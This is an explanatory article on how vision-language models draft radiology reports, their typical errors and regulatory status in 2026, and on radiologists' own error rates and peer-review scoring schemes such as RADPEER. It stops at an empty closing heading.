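# Overseeing machine-written medical image reports with radiology's error-review practices

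## What is an image report, and how does a machine write one?

A radiology report is the written interpretation of a medical image such as an X-ray or a CT scan (a set of cross-sectional X-ray pictures). A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in imaging, writes and signs it. The doctors treating the patient mostly act on the text, and many never look closely at the pictures. AI systems can now draft the report, which a radiologist then has to check and correct. For more than seventy years, radiologists have measured how often they disagree with each other, and they have tried several ways of catching one another's mistakes, with mixed success. That record is probably the best guide to how well they will catch a machine's mistakes.

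### From scan to signed report

A report starts with an order. For example, an emergency doctor requests a chest X-ray for a coughing patient and notes the reason. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into nine stages, from the order through billing, scheduling and image acquisition to interpretation, reporting and follow-up. The early stages affect the text of the report. Referrals are often incomplete, so the radiologist has to piece together the patient's history from scattered notes. That history matters because a hazy patch at the base of one lung means something different in a patient with a fever than in one who had chest surgery last week.

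The radiologist compares the new images with any earlier scans of the same patient, which help show whether a finding matters. A small lung nodule that was the same size three years ago is probably harmless. If last year's scan shows clear lung in the same spot, the nodule needs attention.

The radiologist then writes the report, usually by dictation. A typical report gives the reason for the examination and lists the earlier scans used for comparison. The "findings" section describes what the images show, organ by organ. The "impression" section condenses this into a conclusion and, where needed, adds a recommended next step. For example, the findings might include "small left pleural effusion, new since 3 March" (fluid around the lung), and the impression might be "new left effusion; suggest repeat X-ray". A hurried clinician may read only the impression, so a mistake there can do more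 damage than the same mistake earlier in the report.

The text is a draft report until a responsible radiologist checks and signs it. It then becomes the final report, which clinicians act on. Patients also read these reports, and they open nearly half of them before the ordering doctor does, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026).

In teaching hospitals, drafting and signing have long been separate jobs. A resident, a doctor in specialist training, studies the images and writes the draft. A senior radiologist then checks the draft against the same images, corrects any errors and signs it. At night, the resident's draft may guide treatment for hours before a senior radiologist reviews it, and if the senior's reading differs in the morning, someone has to phone the ward.

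Machine drafts enter at this same point, but a model differs from a trainee in some ways. A senior radiologist learns which residents report too many fractures, and can ask a resident to explain a doubtful sentence. Residents also learn from correction, whereas a given version of a model will repeat a mistake in every hospital that runs it until the developer makes a change. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), Louis Blankemeier, who heads the drafting company Cognita, says the radiologist's job shifts from dictating a report to checking and editing one. Blankemeier calls this "a very challenging problem", given how long some reports are.

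### How the software produces text

Most systems that draft reports from images are vision-language models, AI models that take images as input and produce text. They work in roughly three steps.

1. An image encoder, a neural network, converts the pixels into long lists of numbers that represent visual patterns such as edges, textures and shapes.
2. A connecting layer converts those numbers into a form that a language model can take as input, alongside any text that the hospital supplies, such as the reason for the scan.
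3. The language model generates the report one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the image numbers and the words so far, and picks a likely one.

In symbols, the model assigns a whole report the probability

P(report | images) = P(word 1 | images) × P(word 2 | word 1, images) × P(word 3 | words 1–2, images) × …

Developers train the model on past images paired with radiologists' reports on them. They adjust the model's internal weights step by step so that it gives higher probability to the words in the real reports. This takes a great many pairs. The South Korean model KARA-CXR learned from 8.8 million chest X-ray reports from 42 institutions in South Korea and the United States, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*.

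The training rewards text that resembles what a radiologist would have written. Such text is usually true of the image, but not always. Real reports often contain phrases like "unchanged from the previous study", because the radiologist had the previous study open. A model trained on single images paired with such reports learns that "unchanged" is a likely word after, say, a description of a pacemaker, and it will use the word for a patient whose earlier scans it never received. None of the three steps above checks the sentence against an archive. Details that the radiologist took from the referral, such as a recent operation, can appear in a draft in the same way.

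The same mechanism can also hide disease. When the image numbers carry only weak evidence of an abnormality, the patterns the language model learned from reports have more influence on the next word. Reports usually describe most organs as normal, so the model is likely to produce a fluent sentence that describes an abnormal organ as normal.

One remedy is to give the model the information the radiologist had. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company describes drafting software that takes in the current image along with relevant earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history. This removes one cause of invented comparisons, though a model can still misdescribe a real earlier scan. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring and precisely locating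 findings, and that they can still hallucinate. In Hong's experience, the models vary a lot, largely according to whether their training data came from outpatient centres, emergency rooms or intensive care.

### Software that looks similar

Most AI in radiology has a narrower task than writing reports. Flagging software looks for one or a few findings and marks the image or moves it up the queue, and the radiologist still writes the whole report. For example, AZmed's AZchest, which has two clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), helps detect lung nodules and triages X-rays for pleural effusion and pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung).

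Other software works only on text. It tidies up the findings a radiologist has dictated or condenses them into an impression. Such a tool can drop the "no" from "no fracture", but it cannot overlook a fracture, because it never processes the image.

Commercial products increasingly mix these functions. Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026) describes Reporting Pro, which combines speech recognition and machine-written impressions with findings from image-analysis AI. The same publication's *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes HOPPR's Presto, which collects findings from whichever AI models a practice has chosen and places them in each radiologist's own templates. Such a draft looks much like a vision-language model's, but its errors come from the separate detection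 models and from the step that combines their findings.

US regulation also distinguishes between software that analyses images and software that works with words. The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026, and the American College of Radiology (ACR) reads the revision as keeping any function that analyses medical images to generate diagnostic recommendations under the agency's oversight. The FDA is more lenient towards software that summarises a radiologist's own findings for the radiologist to review and finalise; National Law Review reproduces this example from the guidance. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* draws the same distinction and notes that the guidance is not binding.

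### Ways for a draft to be wrong

In this example, a chest X-ray shows a small pneumothorax on the left and nothing else abnormal. The software received only this image.

| Type of error | Draft text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | "Nodule in the right lung" | The "nodule" is the shadow of a nipple |
| Omission | "Lungs are clear" | The pneumothorax is visible and the draft leaves it out |
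| Wrong side | "Small right pneumothorax" | It is on the left |
| Wrong severity | "Large left pneumothorax" | It is small, and may need only observation |
| Hallucination | "Pneumothorax smaller than yesterday" | The software received no image from yesterday |

Here, a hallucination is report content that the images and supplied information do not support. Researchers define the word differently, and some would also count the false nodule. The other categories overlap too. A strict scorer could count the wrong-side sentence twice, as a missed left pneumothorax and an invented right one, so two studies can get different error totals from identical drafts.

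To call any of these an error, we need a better answer to compare the draft with, called the reference standard. It might be a later CT scan or the verdict of an expert panel. Two numbers then describe how well a reader or a program handles a particular finding, judged against that standard. Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding in which the reader or program reports it. Specificity is the share of images without the finding in which the reader or program does not report it.

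How often a flag is right depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of images that have the finding. For lung nodules, AZmed reports that AZchest has a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 82.9%, according to AuntMinnie's *AZmed secures two FDA clearances for its AI chest x-ray software*. Suppose those figures hold for a batch of 1,000 X-rays, of which 50 show a nodule. The software flags about 44 of the 50 and misses 6. It also flags about 162 of the 950 X-rays without a nodule, so about one flag in five is right. If 200 of the 1,000 have nodules, the software makes about 177 correct flags and 137 false ones, so more than half are right. A radiologist at a screening clinic and one on a cancer ward could therefore form very different opinions of the same product.

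Specificity matters more when software drafts whole reports, because each draft covers many findings. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that makers of single-finding tools have mostly had to show high sensitivity, while a report generator must also be highly specific. If software checks for 57 findings with 99% specificity on each, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a completely normal X-ray produces no false findings is 0.99^57, or about 56%. The other 44% of normal patients would get a draft with at least one false finding. Real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult images, which would lower that share.

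Blankemeier told Palmer that testing every possible finding separately would be "infeasible", and evaluators often judge the draft as a whole. For KARA-CXR, Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues had seven chest radiologists independently rate whether each draft was clinically acceptable, without preparing reference reports, according to AuntMinnie. Such a rating is closer to the decision a signing radiologist makes, but it is a less strict standard than a CT scan, because a panel looking at an X-ray can miss the same faint tumour that the software missed.

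### Where the products stand in December 2026

Palmer reported that, as of late June 2026, the FDA had not authorised any software that drafts reports directly from images, and that companies may not sell such software in the United States until it does. The FDA appears not to have cleared any by early December. But American radiologists were already using these tools on real patients' images in research studies that ethics boards had approved, including at practices belonging to the large group Radiology Partners.

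Three drafting products are known to hold an FDA Breakthrough Device Designation, and two have full approval in South Korea.

| Product | Status | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | US Breakthrough designation | March |
| Aidoc First Read | US Breakthrough designation; investigational | June |
| Harrison.ai draft reporting | US Breakthrough designation; investigational | November |
| Soombit.ai AIRead-CXR | South Korean approval, Class 3 | April |
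| Deepnoid M4CXR | South Korean approval, Class 3 | June |

Cognita's breakthrough designation was the first for a generative model in radiology, according to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. The FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* explains that a device qualifies if it "provides for more effective treatment or diagnosis" of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions and meets at least one other criterion. The company then gets more contact with FDA staff during development and priority when it submits the device for review, but the device must still meet the ordinary standards of safety and effectiveness before it can be sold. A company can request the designation at any time before it applies for permission to sell the device. By the end of 2025 the FDA had granted 1,246 designations, and 185 of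 those devices, about 15%, had received marketing authorisation. Many of the rest are presumably still in development, so 15% is not a pass rate. The FDA generally keeps designations confidential unless the company announces them, so other drafting products may hold one.

A designation can also cover much less than the product. Aidoc intends First Read to draft reports on more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). In a footnote to its announcement, Aidoc (2026) specifies that the designation applies to four life-threatening ones. The company received another designation in September 2026 for software that only flags suspicious chest X-rays (Hall, 2026, *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*).

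South Korea has moved faster. In January 2025 its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety issued a guideline for approving generative AI medical devices, which the law firm Shin & Kim describes as the first in the world in *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025). Soombit.ai's AIRead-CXR was approved on 1 April 2026. Baek (2026) reports in *숨빗AI, 시리즈A·스케일업 팁스로 150억원 확보* that it covers at least 57 findings and produces a draft in one or two seconds. The company aims to launch a version for CT scans in 2027 and plans to seek American and European authorisation.

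M4CXR, which drafts text on 41 types of finding, followed in June. Deepnoid supported its application with a trial on existing images from several hospitals, which Kim (2026) describes in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*. The trial found that the rate of wrong diagnoses in the software's drafts was "not inferior" to the rate in radiologists' own reports, which in trials of this type means that it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The comparison does not show how accurate a report is after a radiologist has edited the machine's draft. The result is also less reassuring if the radiologists themselves were often wrong.

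## How often are radiologists' own reports wrong?

Writers on radiology error often cite two figures, that radiologists get 3–5% of their daily reports wrong and that they get about 30% of abnormal examinations wrong. Both can be true because the first figure also counts reports on normal examinations. Published rates vary widely, from about one examination in 700 to more than one in three, depending on who checked the reports and how. Most of these rates count disagreements between doctors, which are not always mistakes.

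### The tuberculosis films

The first measurements were a by-product of a 1940s study by the US Veterans Administration, which wanted to know which kind of chest X-ray was best for finding tuberculosis. About 1,200 people at one of its institutions were X-rayed in four formats, from 35-millimetre film up to the full-size film that hospitals used. Five radiologists and chest specialists met to agree on terms, then read every film independently. Two to three months later they read the full-size films again.

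Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, reported that one reader called 50 of the 1,256 full-size films positive and another called 100 positive. At the first reading, one of the five readers missed 22% of the films that the same person called positive at the second. Readers differed so much that relying on any one of them could give a misleading ranking of the formats.

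Nobody knew which of the people had tuberculosis, and the only way to find out was to use one of the methods being tested. Yerushalmy therefore counted a person as positive if at least three of the five readers called their full-size film positive, which gave 61 cases. The majority vote on each of the other formats missed the same 10% of those cases. Much of this research still relies on agreement among several experts, despite the risk that they all overlook the same shadow.

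The Californian radiologist L. Henry Garland published a follow-up, *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949). According to *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023), the two reports found about 30% disagreement between readers and about 20% disagreement between repeat readings by the same reader. Teams in Denmark and the Netherlands soon repeated the work, and many later studies found similar percentages. In south Wales, doctors examining coal miners could not agree on which X-rays showed enough lung disease to justify compensation.

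*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives Garland's result as a 33% error rate on positive films, judged against the consensus of a group of experts. The 30% can hardly be a share of all films, because in the 1947 series, the reader with 50 positives and the reader with 100 could have disagreed about at most 150 films, or 12% of the total. Some later accounts are unclear about this. *Let us talk about mistakes*, for example, describes 30% as the discrepancy rate in a study of 5,000 chest X-rays, which reads as though 30% of all the films were in dispute.

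### Two figures, two denominators

Garland gives an example in *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (1959). Suppose 10 of 100 films are abnormal, and a reader misses three of those and reports disease on two normal films. The reader is wrong on only 5% of the films, but misses 30% of the disease they were taken to find.

Here is the same sum for 1,000 examinations, leaving out false alarms on normal ones for simplicity:

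| | Examinations | Misread | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Normal | 880 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |

Leonard Berlin, an American radiologist who published extensively on error, did much to establish the modern practice of quoting the two figures together. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) takes both from him. In Radiology Business' *Q&A with Leonard Berlin, MD*, Berlin calls 25–30% "a research figure" and 3–4% the realistic error rate for a normal day's work.

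Estimates of the everyday error rate come largely from studies in which colleagues re-read ordinary reports. In a 1998 study of six radiology departments by Siegle and colleagues, reviewers disagreed with the original reading in 4.4% of about 11,000 examinations, according to Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*. (HealthManagement's *Auditing radiology reports* gives the sample as 1,100 and says 3% of reports fell below the standard of care.) In 1999 Robinson and colleagues had three radiologists independently read X-rays from 402 emergency patients. Any two of them had major disagreements in 5–9% of cases, and the researchers used this to estimate that each reader was wrong in 3–6%. HealthManagement (2007) cites several sets of performance-review data with averages between 3% and 5%.

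A count of disagreements leaves out whatever both readers miss. Suppose a colleague re-reads the 1,000 examinations in the table and also misses 36 of the 120 abnormal ones, independently of the original radiologist. They will both miss about 11 of the same examinations, so the comparison will reveal only about 25 of the original radiologist's 36 errors, and a true error rate of 3.6% will look like 2.5%. Real readers probably share more misses than this, since a faint lesion is hard for everyone to see, so even more errors would stay hidden.

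Radiologists can also misread both 30% of abnormal examinations and 3–5% of all examinations only if 10–17% of examinations are abnormal. Many hospital lists have a much higher share of abnormal examinations. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, 41% of 1,006 X-rays were abnormal, and the readers missed 67 findings. If no X-ray had more than one missed finding, they misread 6.7% of all the X-rays, or about 16% of the abnormal ones. A 30% miss rate among the abnormal X-rays would have put the overall rate above 12%. So 30% looks too high for ordinary fractures, and 3–5% is probably too low for a list of CT scans from a cancer ward.

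Some authors now apply the higher figure to whole categories of scan. Maskell, in *The practice of radiology needs to change*, puts the error rate at 3–5% in daily practice, "rising to 20% to 30%" for more complex examinations such as CT and MRI. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* (Morozov, Guseva and colleagues, 2018) provides the best check on this. Experts reviewed 23,199 CT and MRI examinations picked at random from Moscow's outpatient hospitals. They found a clinically significant discrepancy, meaning one that could hypothetically affect treatment or quality of life, in 6% of cases and an insignificant one in another 19%. Maskell's range is therefore about right if every discrepancy counts as an error, but roughly four times too high if only the significant ones do.

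### What moves the rate

Measured error rates may depend more on how hard anyone looks for errors than on anything else. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* reports 4,294 major discrepancies among 2.9 million examinations at a company that reads scans remotely, a rate of 0.15%. At a large American teaching hospital, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, counted 2.36 errors per 1,000 CT and MRI examinations, or 0.24%. They included errors found when radiologists re-read three of their colleagues' examinations, chosen at random, on each shift, and errors in reports that were later amended. They acknowledge that this caught only a fraction of the errors. The Moscow rate for clinically significant discrepancies is 25 times as high, but the American radiologists are unlikely to have been 25 times as accurate.

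Error rates vary with the type of scan and the disease. Brady cites a 2001 review by Goddard and colleagues in which the rate of clinically significant errors ranged from 2% to 20% depending on the type of investigation. The Moscow experts found significant discrepancies in 9% of cancer examinations and 5% of cardiovascular ones.

Measured error rates vary with the specialisms of the radiologist who wrote the report and the one who checks it. Brady recounts that when specialist neuroradiologists in Britain re-read neurological scans that general radiologists had reported, they found major discrepancies in 13%. Geijer and Geijer report that when American neuroradiologists re-read the work of neuroradiologists at the same institution, the rate of clinically significant discrepancies was 2%. This gap can't all be due to skill. The British scans came through a second-opinion service, which probably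 attracts difficult cases, and colleagues who work side by side may share blind spots. On emergency head CTs, specialist review found clinically significant errors in only 4 of 1,081.

**Individual readers.** Brady argues that "bad radiologists" cannot be the only cause of such persistent discrepancy rates. In the Moscow results, however, 11% of the radiologists and 17% of the technicians accounted for 90% of the examinations with imperfections. The imperfections included technical faults such as badly positioned patients, so they don't measure diagnostic skill alone.

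Checking a radiologist's report against a colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks directly inside the bowel, is a stricter test than comparing it with a colleague's opinion. By that test, the average radiologist missed about 30% of visible lesions on barium enemas, an older X-ray examination of the bowel. Brady points out that colonoscopists make mistakes too.

**Hindsight.** A doctor who knows a patient has cancer can look back at earlier images knowing what to look for and roughly where. In a 1993 study that Brady summarises, radiologists re-examined earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They identified signs of cancer in 41% when they didn't know about the later findings, and in 75% when they did. A fresh reader would therefore also have missed nearly half of the "missed" cancers identified in the informed review. In a 1983 lung screening study, 90% of the cancers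 were visible in retrospect on older X-rays, in one case 53 months older, but that figure is a poor estimate of how often the original readers should have found them.

Clinical information from the referral made only a small difference when five experienced radiologists read the same plain X-rays twice, five months apart. Their average accuracy was 77% without it and 80% with it.

**Workload.** Errors at the remote-reading company peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift. Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, against 68 for all shifts. Part of that difference is inevitable, because a radiologist who reads more scans has more chances to make a mistake. Ivanovic and colleagues avoided this problem by counting errors per examination. They found 1.34 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts of 19 examinations or fewer, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. They could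 not adjust for how complicated each scan was, and their data come from one hospital.

Evidence on night work is less consistent. At the Mayo Clinic, the error rate on body CTs rose from 2.5% earlier in the night shift to 3.7% late in it, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift*. A study cited in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* found major discrepancy rates of 0.13% during the day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT. In the fracture study above, the shifts did not differ significantly.

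### Not seen, or seen and misjudged

Radiologists divide their errors into two kinds. In a perceptual error, the radiologist fails to notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. In an interpretive (or cognitive) error, the radiologist notices the abnormality but misjudges what it means, for example by calling a tumour a scar. Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and interpretive errors at 20–40%.

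*Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014) has the most detailed breakdown, classifying errors that senior radiologists made at a US Army hospital over eight years. Brady gives the shares below, based on 1,269 errors. The last column is inference about what a machine-written draft might do.

| Type of error | Share | Possible effect of a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Visible abnormality not reported | 42% | Helps if the draft mentions it |
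| Search stopped after one abnormality | 22% | Helps if the draft lists the others; may worsen if it lists only one |
| Abnormality seen but put down to the wrong cause | 9% | Could go either way |
| Abnormality outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image | 7% | Helps if the software analyses every image |
| Uncritical reliance on a previous report | 6% | May worsen |
| Earlier scans not consulted | 5% | Helps only if the software receives them |
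| Inaccurate or incomplete history | 2% | Little, unless the software has better information |

Failures to see something (not reported, search stopped, outside the area of interest) add up to 71% of errors. A draft can help most with these, since a radiologist who reads "nodule in the left upper lobe" will presumably look there. But if the software leaves out the nodule and describes the lungs as normal, the draft gives the radiologist no reason to look again.

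Relying on a previous report is the closest human parallel to checking a machine's draft. A radiologist who first reads a colleague's earlier opinion is more likely to repeat it, including any mistakes. AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams* reports that in 30% of Kim and Mansfield's cases, radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination. Some of those abnormalities must have been hard to see, so the 30% overstates the influence of the earlier report. But a machine's draft gives the radiologist an existing opinion on every examination, even when there is no earlier report.

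These shares are less reliable than they look. Kim and Mansfield's cases came from problem-case conferences, so they are not a random sample of errors. When a report doesn't mention a shadow, it is also hard to tell whether the radiologist never saw it or saw it and dismissed it. Interpretive errors can even outnumber perceptual ones. Geijer and Geijer describe a study of 206 trauma CTs from outside hospitals in which local radiologists disagreed with 12% of the original readings, or about 25 cases, and classed 70% of the discrepancies as interpretive and only 26% as perceptual. The sample is small, but where most errors are interpretive, a draft that only points out abnormalities would fix few of them, and one that explains abnormalities wrongly could add more.

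Software can also check an image after the radiologist has finished. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares a radiologist's marks on a chest X-ray with its own and flags areas that the radiologist left unmarked. In a test, it found 78% of the missed abnormalities, and 44% of its flags were correct. However, the researchers had created the misses by deleting one of the radiologists' marks at random in about 30% of abnormal images. Abnormalities that radiologists really overlook are likely to be fainter, and so harder for software to find too.

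### From disagreement to harm

Two competent radiologists can reasonably disagree about whether to mention a faint shadow. Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" for such cases and reserves "error" for a reading that departs substantially from what the radiologist's peers would agree on. Even that definition is loose. At Massachusetts General Hospital, three experienced abdominal radiologists blindly re-read 60 CT scans, half of which they had originally reported themselves. They had major discrepancies with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. Many abdominal scans probably allow more than one defensible report, and a researcher looking for differences will find them, so these figures probably overstate how often the radiologists were wrong.

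Most disagreements change nothing for the patient. The first two rows below come from Geijer and Geijer's review, the third from Brady, and the last from Diagnostic Imaging.

| Scans re-read | Disagreement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 512 CTs of the abdomen and pelvis after injury | 30%, of any kind | Care changed in 2.3% |
| 143 CTs of cancer patients, re-read at another hospital | 17%, major | Treatment changed in 3% |
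| CTs of cancer patients, 2008 study | 31–37%, of any kind | Cancer stage changed in 19%, treatment in up to 23% |
| 550 emergency CTs, first read remotely overnight | 5.8%, major | One adverse event |

The cancer studies differ too much to give a single estimate of how often a disagreement has consequences. In cancer care, the choice of treatment can depend on whether one lymph node looks enlarged, so a small difference in reading can matter a great deal. Counts of major discrepancies can also overstate the original reader's mistakes. In the overnight study, the researchers attributed only 8 of the 32 major discrepancies to a misreading by the remote radiologist. Trainees' drafts also have far fewer serious discrepancies than discrepancies overall. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), senior doctors disagreed with 14.5% of overnight drafts but rated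 only 1.8% as major discrepancies.

An error that changes a patient's care doesn't always cause harm. In these studies someone re-read the scan, often in time to correct the treatment. Most signed reports never get a second reading, so an error in one may surface only when the disease progresses. In a Dutch study of lung cancer that Brady cites, doctors had missed 19% of the tumours on earlier chest X-rays. The missed tumours had a median diameter of 16 millimetres, and the median delay in diagnosis was 472 days. These figures don't show how many of those patients would have lived longer with an earlier diagnosis, but a delay of more than a year is plainly dangerous in lung cancer.

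The very large totals in this literature count faulty reports and don't measure how many patients were injured. Brady quotes an estimate of 40 million radiologist errors a year worldwide, calculated as 4% of a billion examinations. Maskell estimates that at least a million of England's roughly 40 million annual reports contain errors. Berlin told Radiology Business that most errors are minor and that colleagues correct many of them before they harm patients.

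Malpractice claims record harm more directly. *The role of radiology in diagnostic error*, by Siegal, Stratchko and DeRoo, reviewed 1,325 cases involving radiology. But claims cannot show how often reports harm patients, because many injured patients never sue and some errors are never discovered.

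## How does peer review grade errors, and what does it miss?

Most departments can't check their reports against surgery or an expert panel, so they rely on peer review, in which a colleague re-reads a sample of finished reports and scores them. The usual scale in the United States is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology launched in 2002. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) reports that about a third of American radiologists had taken part by 2013. Reviewers in such programmes usually find a serious disagreement in fewer than one report in 100. Readers who don't see the first report disagree with it far more often, which suggests that peer reviewers overlook or forgive many errors.

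### The RADPEER scale

In a RADPEER score, the number reflects how excusable the mistake was, and the letter reflects whether it was likely to matter to the patient. The definitions below paraphrase the ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, and the examples come from its *RADPEER User Instructions*.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report | |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to be significant | 7 mm lymph node on an abdominal CT |
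| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to be significant | Subtle or early lung cancer, visible on a chest CT in retrospect |
| 3a | Radiologists should get this right most of the time; unlikely to be significant | 2 cm bone cyst on a knee MRI |
| 3b | Radiologists should get this right most of the time; likely to be significant | Small bleed between the brain and the skull on a head CT |

Reviewers score false alarms as well as misses. In one of the ACR's examples of a 3b score, a radiologist mistook a skin fold in a newborn for a pneumothorax, and doctors then inserted a chest tube.

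Suppose a reviewer sees a 14 mm lung nodule on a new chest CT. Last year's CT shows an 8 mm spot in the same place, next to a blood vessel, and last year's report doesn't mention it. The reviewer gives the old report a 1 if they think the spot could just as well have been the vessel, a 2 if it was recognisable as a nodule but many colleagues would have missed it, and a 3 if most would have found it.

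The letter is also hard to assign. The nodule has grown, which suggests cancer and therefore a "b". But the reviewer knows about the growth only from the new scan, and most 8 mm nodules are harmless. If the patient already had widespread cancer last year, reporting the nodule might have changed nothing. A conscientious reviewer could defend any of the five scores. The ACR gives a subtle lung cancer as an example of a 2b, but the reviewer still has to decide, with hindsight, whether this nodule was subtle.

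The RADPEER software holds back any score of 2b or higher until a department head or committee has reviewed the case, and the committee can change the score. A score of 2a goes to the ACR without that check. The first reviewer's guess about clinical significance can therefore determine whether anyone else looks at the case.

An earlier version of the scale had four numbers and no letters. A 1 meant that the reviewer agreed with the report, and the other scores meant that the reported diagnosis was wrong. A 2 was for a diagnosis that radiologists would not usually get right, a 3 for one they usually should, and a 4 for one they almost always should. The scores did not reflect the consequences for the patient. In O'Keeffe and colleagues' programme, a report that left out a stable, calcified spot on a shoulder blade and another that left out signs of poor blood flow to the heart both scored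 3 or 4.

The ACR first tried an optional rating of clinical significance. Few reviewers used it, because they rarely had enough information about the patient to judge. The present scale requires this rating, given as a letter, with every score above 1. Reviewers know no more about the patient than before, so they presumably now have to guess more often. The ACR also removed the score of 4, which lost little information because reviewers had given it to only about one report in 1,000. It replaced "error in diagnosis" with "discrepancy in interpretation", which better describes what a second opinion can establish.

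### Grading by consequence

Other schemes don't take into account how excusable the mistake was. In the Moscow programme, Morozov and colleagues used four grades: no discrepancy, general remarks (on terminology, for example), a clinically insignificant discrepancy and a clinically significant one. The most serious grade depended only on the possible effect on the patient, so the missed nodule would probably count as clinically significant however faint it was.

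*The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* describes a five-level scale for grading the clinical and therapeutic consequences of each difference between an on-call report and its corrected version. Two senior radiologists graded the differences independently. A correction that added a harmless sinus finding to the report of a scan for suspected stroke was a 2, and one that added a missed fracture was a 4.

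Researchers can also compare only the text of the reports, without judging the consequences of an error. Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, recorded a class 2 discrepancy when only one of two reports mentioned a finding, or when the two differed on whether a lesion had changed. A discrepancy was class 1 if both reports mentioned a finding but differed on its location or severity. This method takes less guesswork, but leaving out a sinus infection and leaving out a tumour can both be class 2.

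A missed tumour is equally dangerous to the patient whether it was faint or obvious. RADPEER's score is useful for judging a radiologist, but a scale that grades an error's consequences better shows whether reports are safe to act on.

### One programme, step by step

O'Keeffe and colleagues ran their pilot at a large group practice in Edmonton, Canada, from September 2009 to March 2010. Ten radiologists reviewed colleagues' reports on X-rays, mammograms, ultrasound and nuclear medicine scans, using the old four-point scale plus a score of 0 for praise.

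1. While a radiologist was reporting new scans, the software picked some of these cases at random. For each, it looked for an earlier scan of the same type and body area that a colleague had reported. It skipped the case if the reviewer had already met a daily target of four to ten reviews, or if the colleague had reached a monthly limit.
2. The reviewer opened the old images and report, as radiologists normally do for comparison anyway, and scored the report. They could do this immediately, after dictating the new report or later.
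3. The colleague received the score. After a 2, 3 or 4, the colleague had to look at the images again and could ask for another opinion, though nobody did.
4. A committee reviewed every 3 and 4.
5. The practice discussed some of these cases at meetings and put them on a secure website for all its radiologists.

The software selected 2,241 cases, and the reviewers completed 1,705 of them (76%). They agreed with the old report in 99.1% of the completed cases and praised it in three. Twelve reports (0.7%) received a 2, 3 or 4. Ten of these received a 3 or 4 (0.6% of completed cases), and the committee judged all ten to be errors. Most of the discrepancies were findings the report had omitted, such as gallstones or a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys fused together).

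Although the pilot left out CT and MRI, which produce more disagreement, its rate of serious disagreement is typical. O'Keeffe and colleagues compare this rate with those in several earlier datasets, including the original multi-hospital RADPEER study by Borgstede and colleagues (2004), figures from an ACR white paper by Jackson and colleagues (2009), and a year of reviews at a children's hospital by Swanson and colleagues (2012).

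| Dataset | Any disagreement (2–4) | "Clinically significant" (3–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Borgstede and colleagues | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Jackson and colleagues | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Swanson and colleagues | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| O'Keeffe and colleagues | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The 1998 study by Siegle and colleagues, which predates RADPEER, is an outlier, with a significant disagreement rate of 3.0%. A larger programme with the same design as the Edmonton pilot had similar results. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* describes this larger programme, in which 66 radiologists at an outpatient practice took part. Reviewers completed 29,044 of 31,293 assigned reviews and disagreed with 0.69% of the reports.

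The label "clinically significant" in these datasets is misleading. It covers scores of 3 and 4 on the old scale, which measured how inexcusable a miss was. Missing a subtle early lung cancer would have scored a 2, and some researchers group 2s with 1s as "concordant", which would count the missed cancer as agreement. This is one reason the rates are so far below the 6% rate of significant discrepancies in Moscow.

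The low rates also make peer review an expensive way to find serious mistakes. At 0.2–0.8%, reviewers have to score between 125 and 500 reports to find one. (O'Keeffe and colleagues say 125 to 200, but the bottom of their range implies 500.)

### Do reviewers agree on the score?

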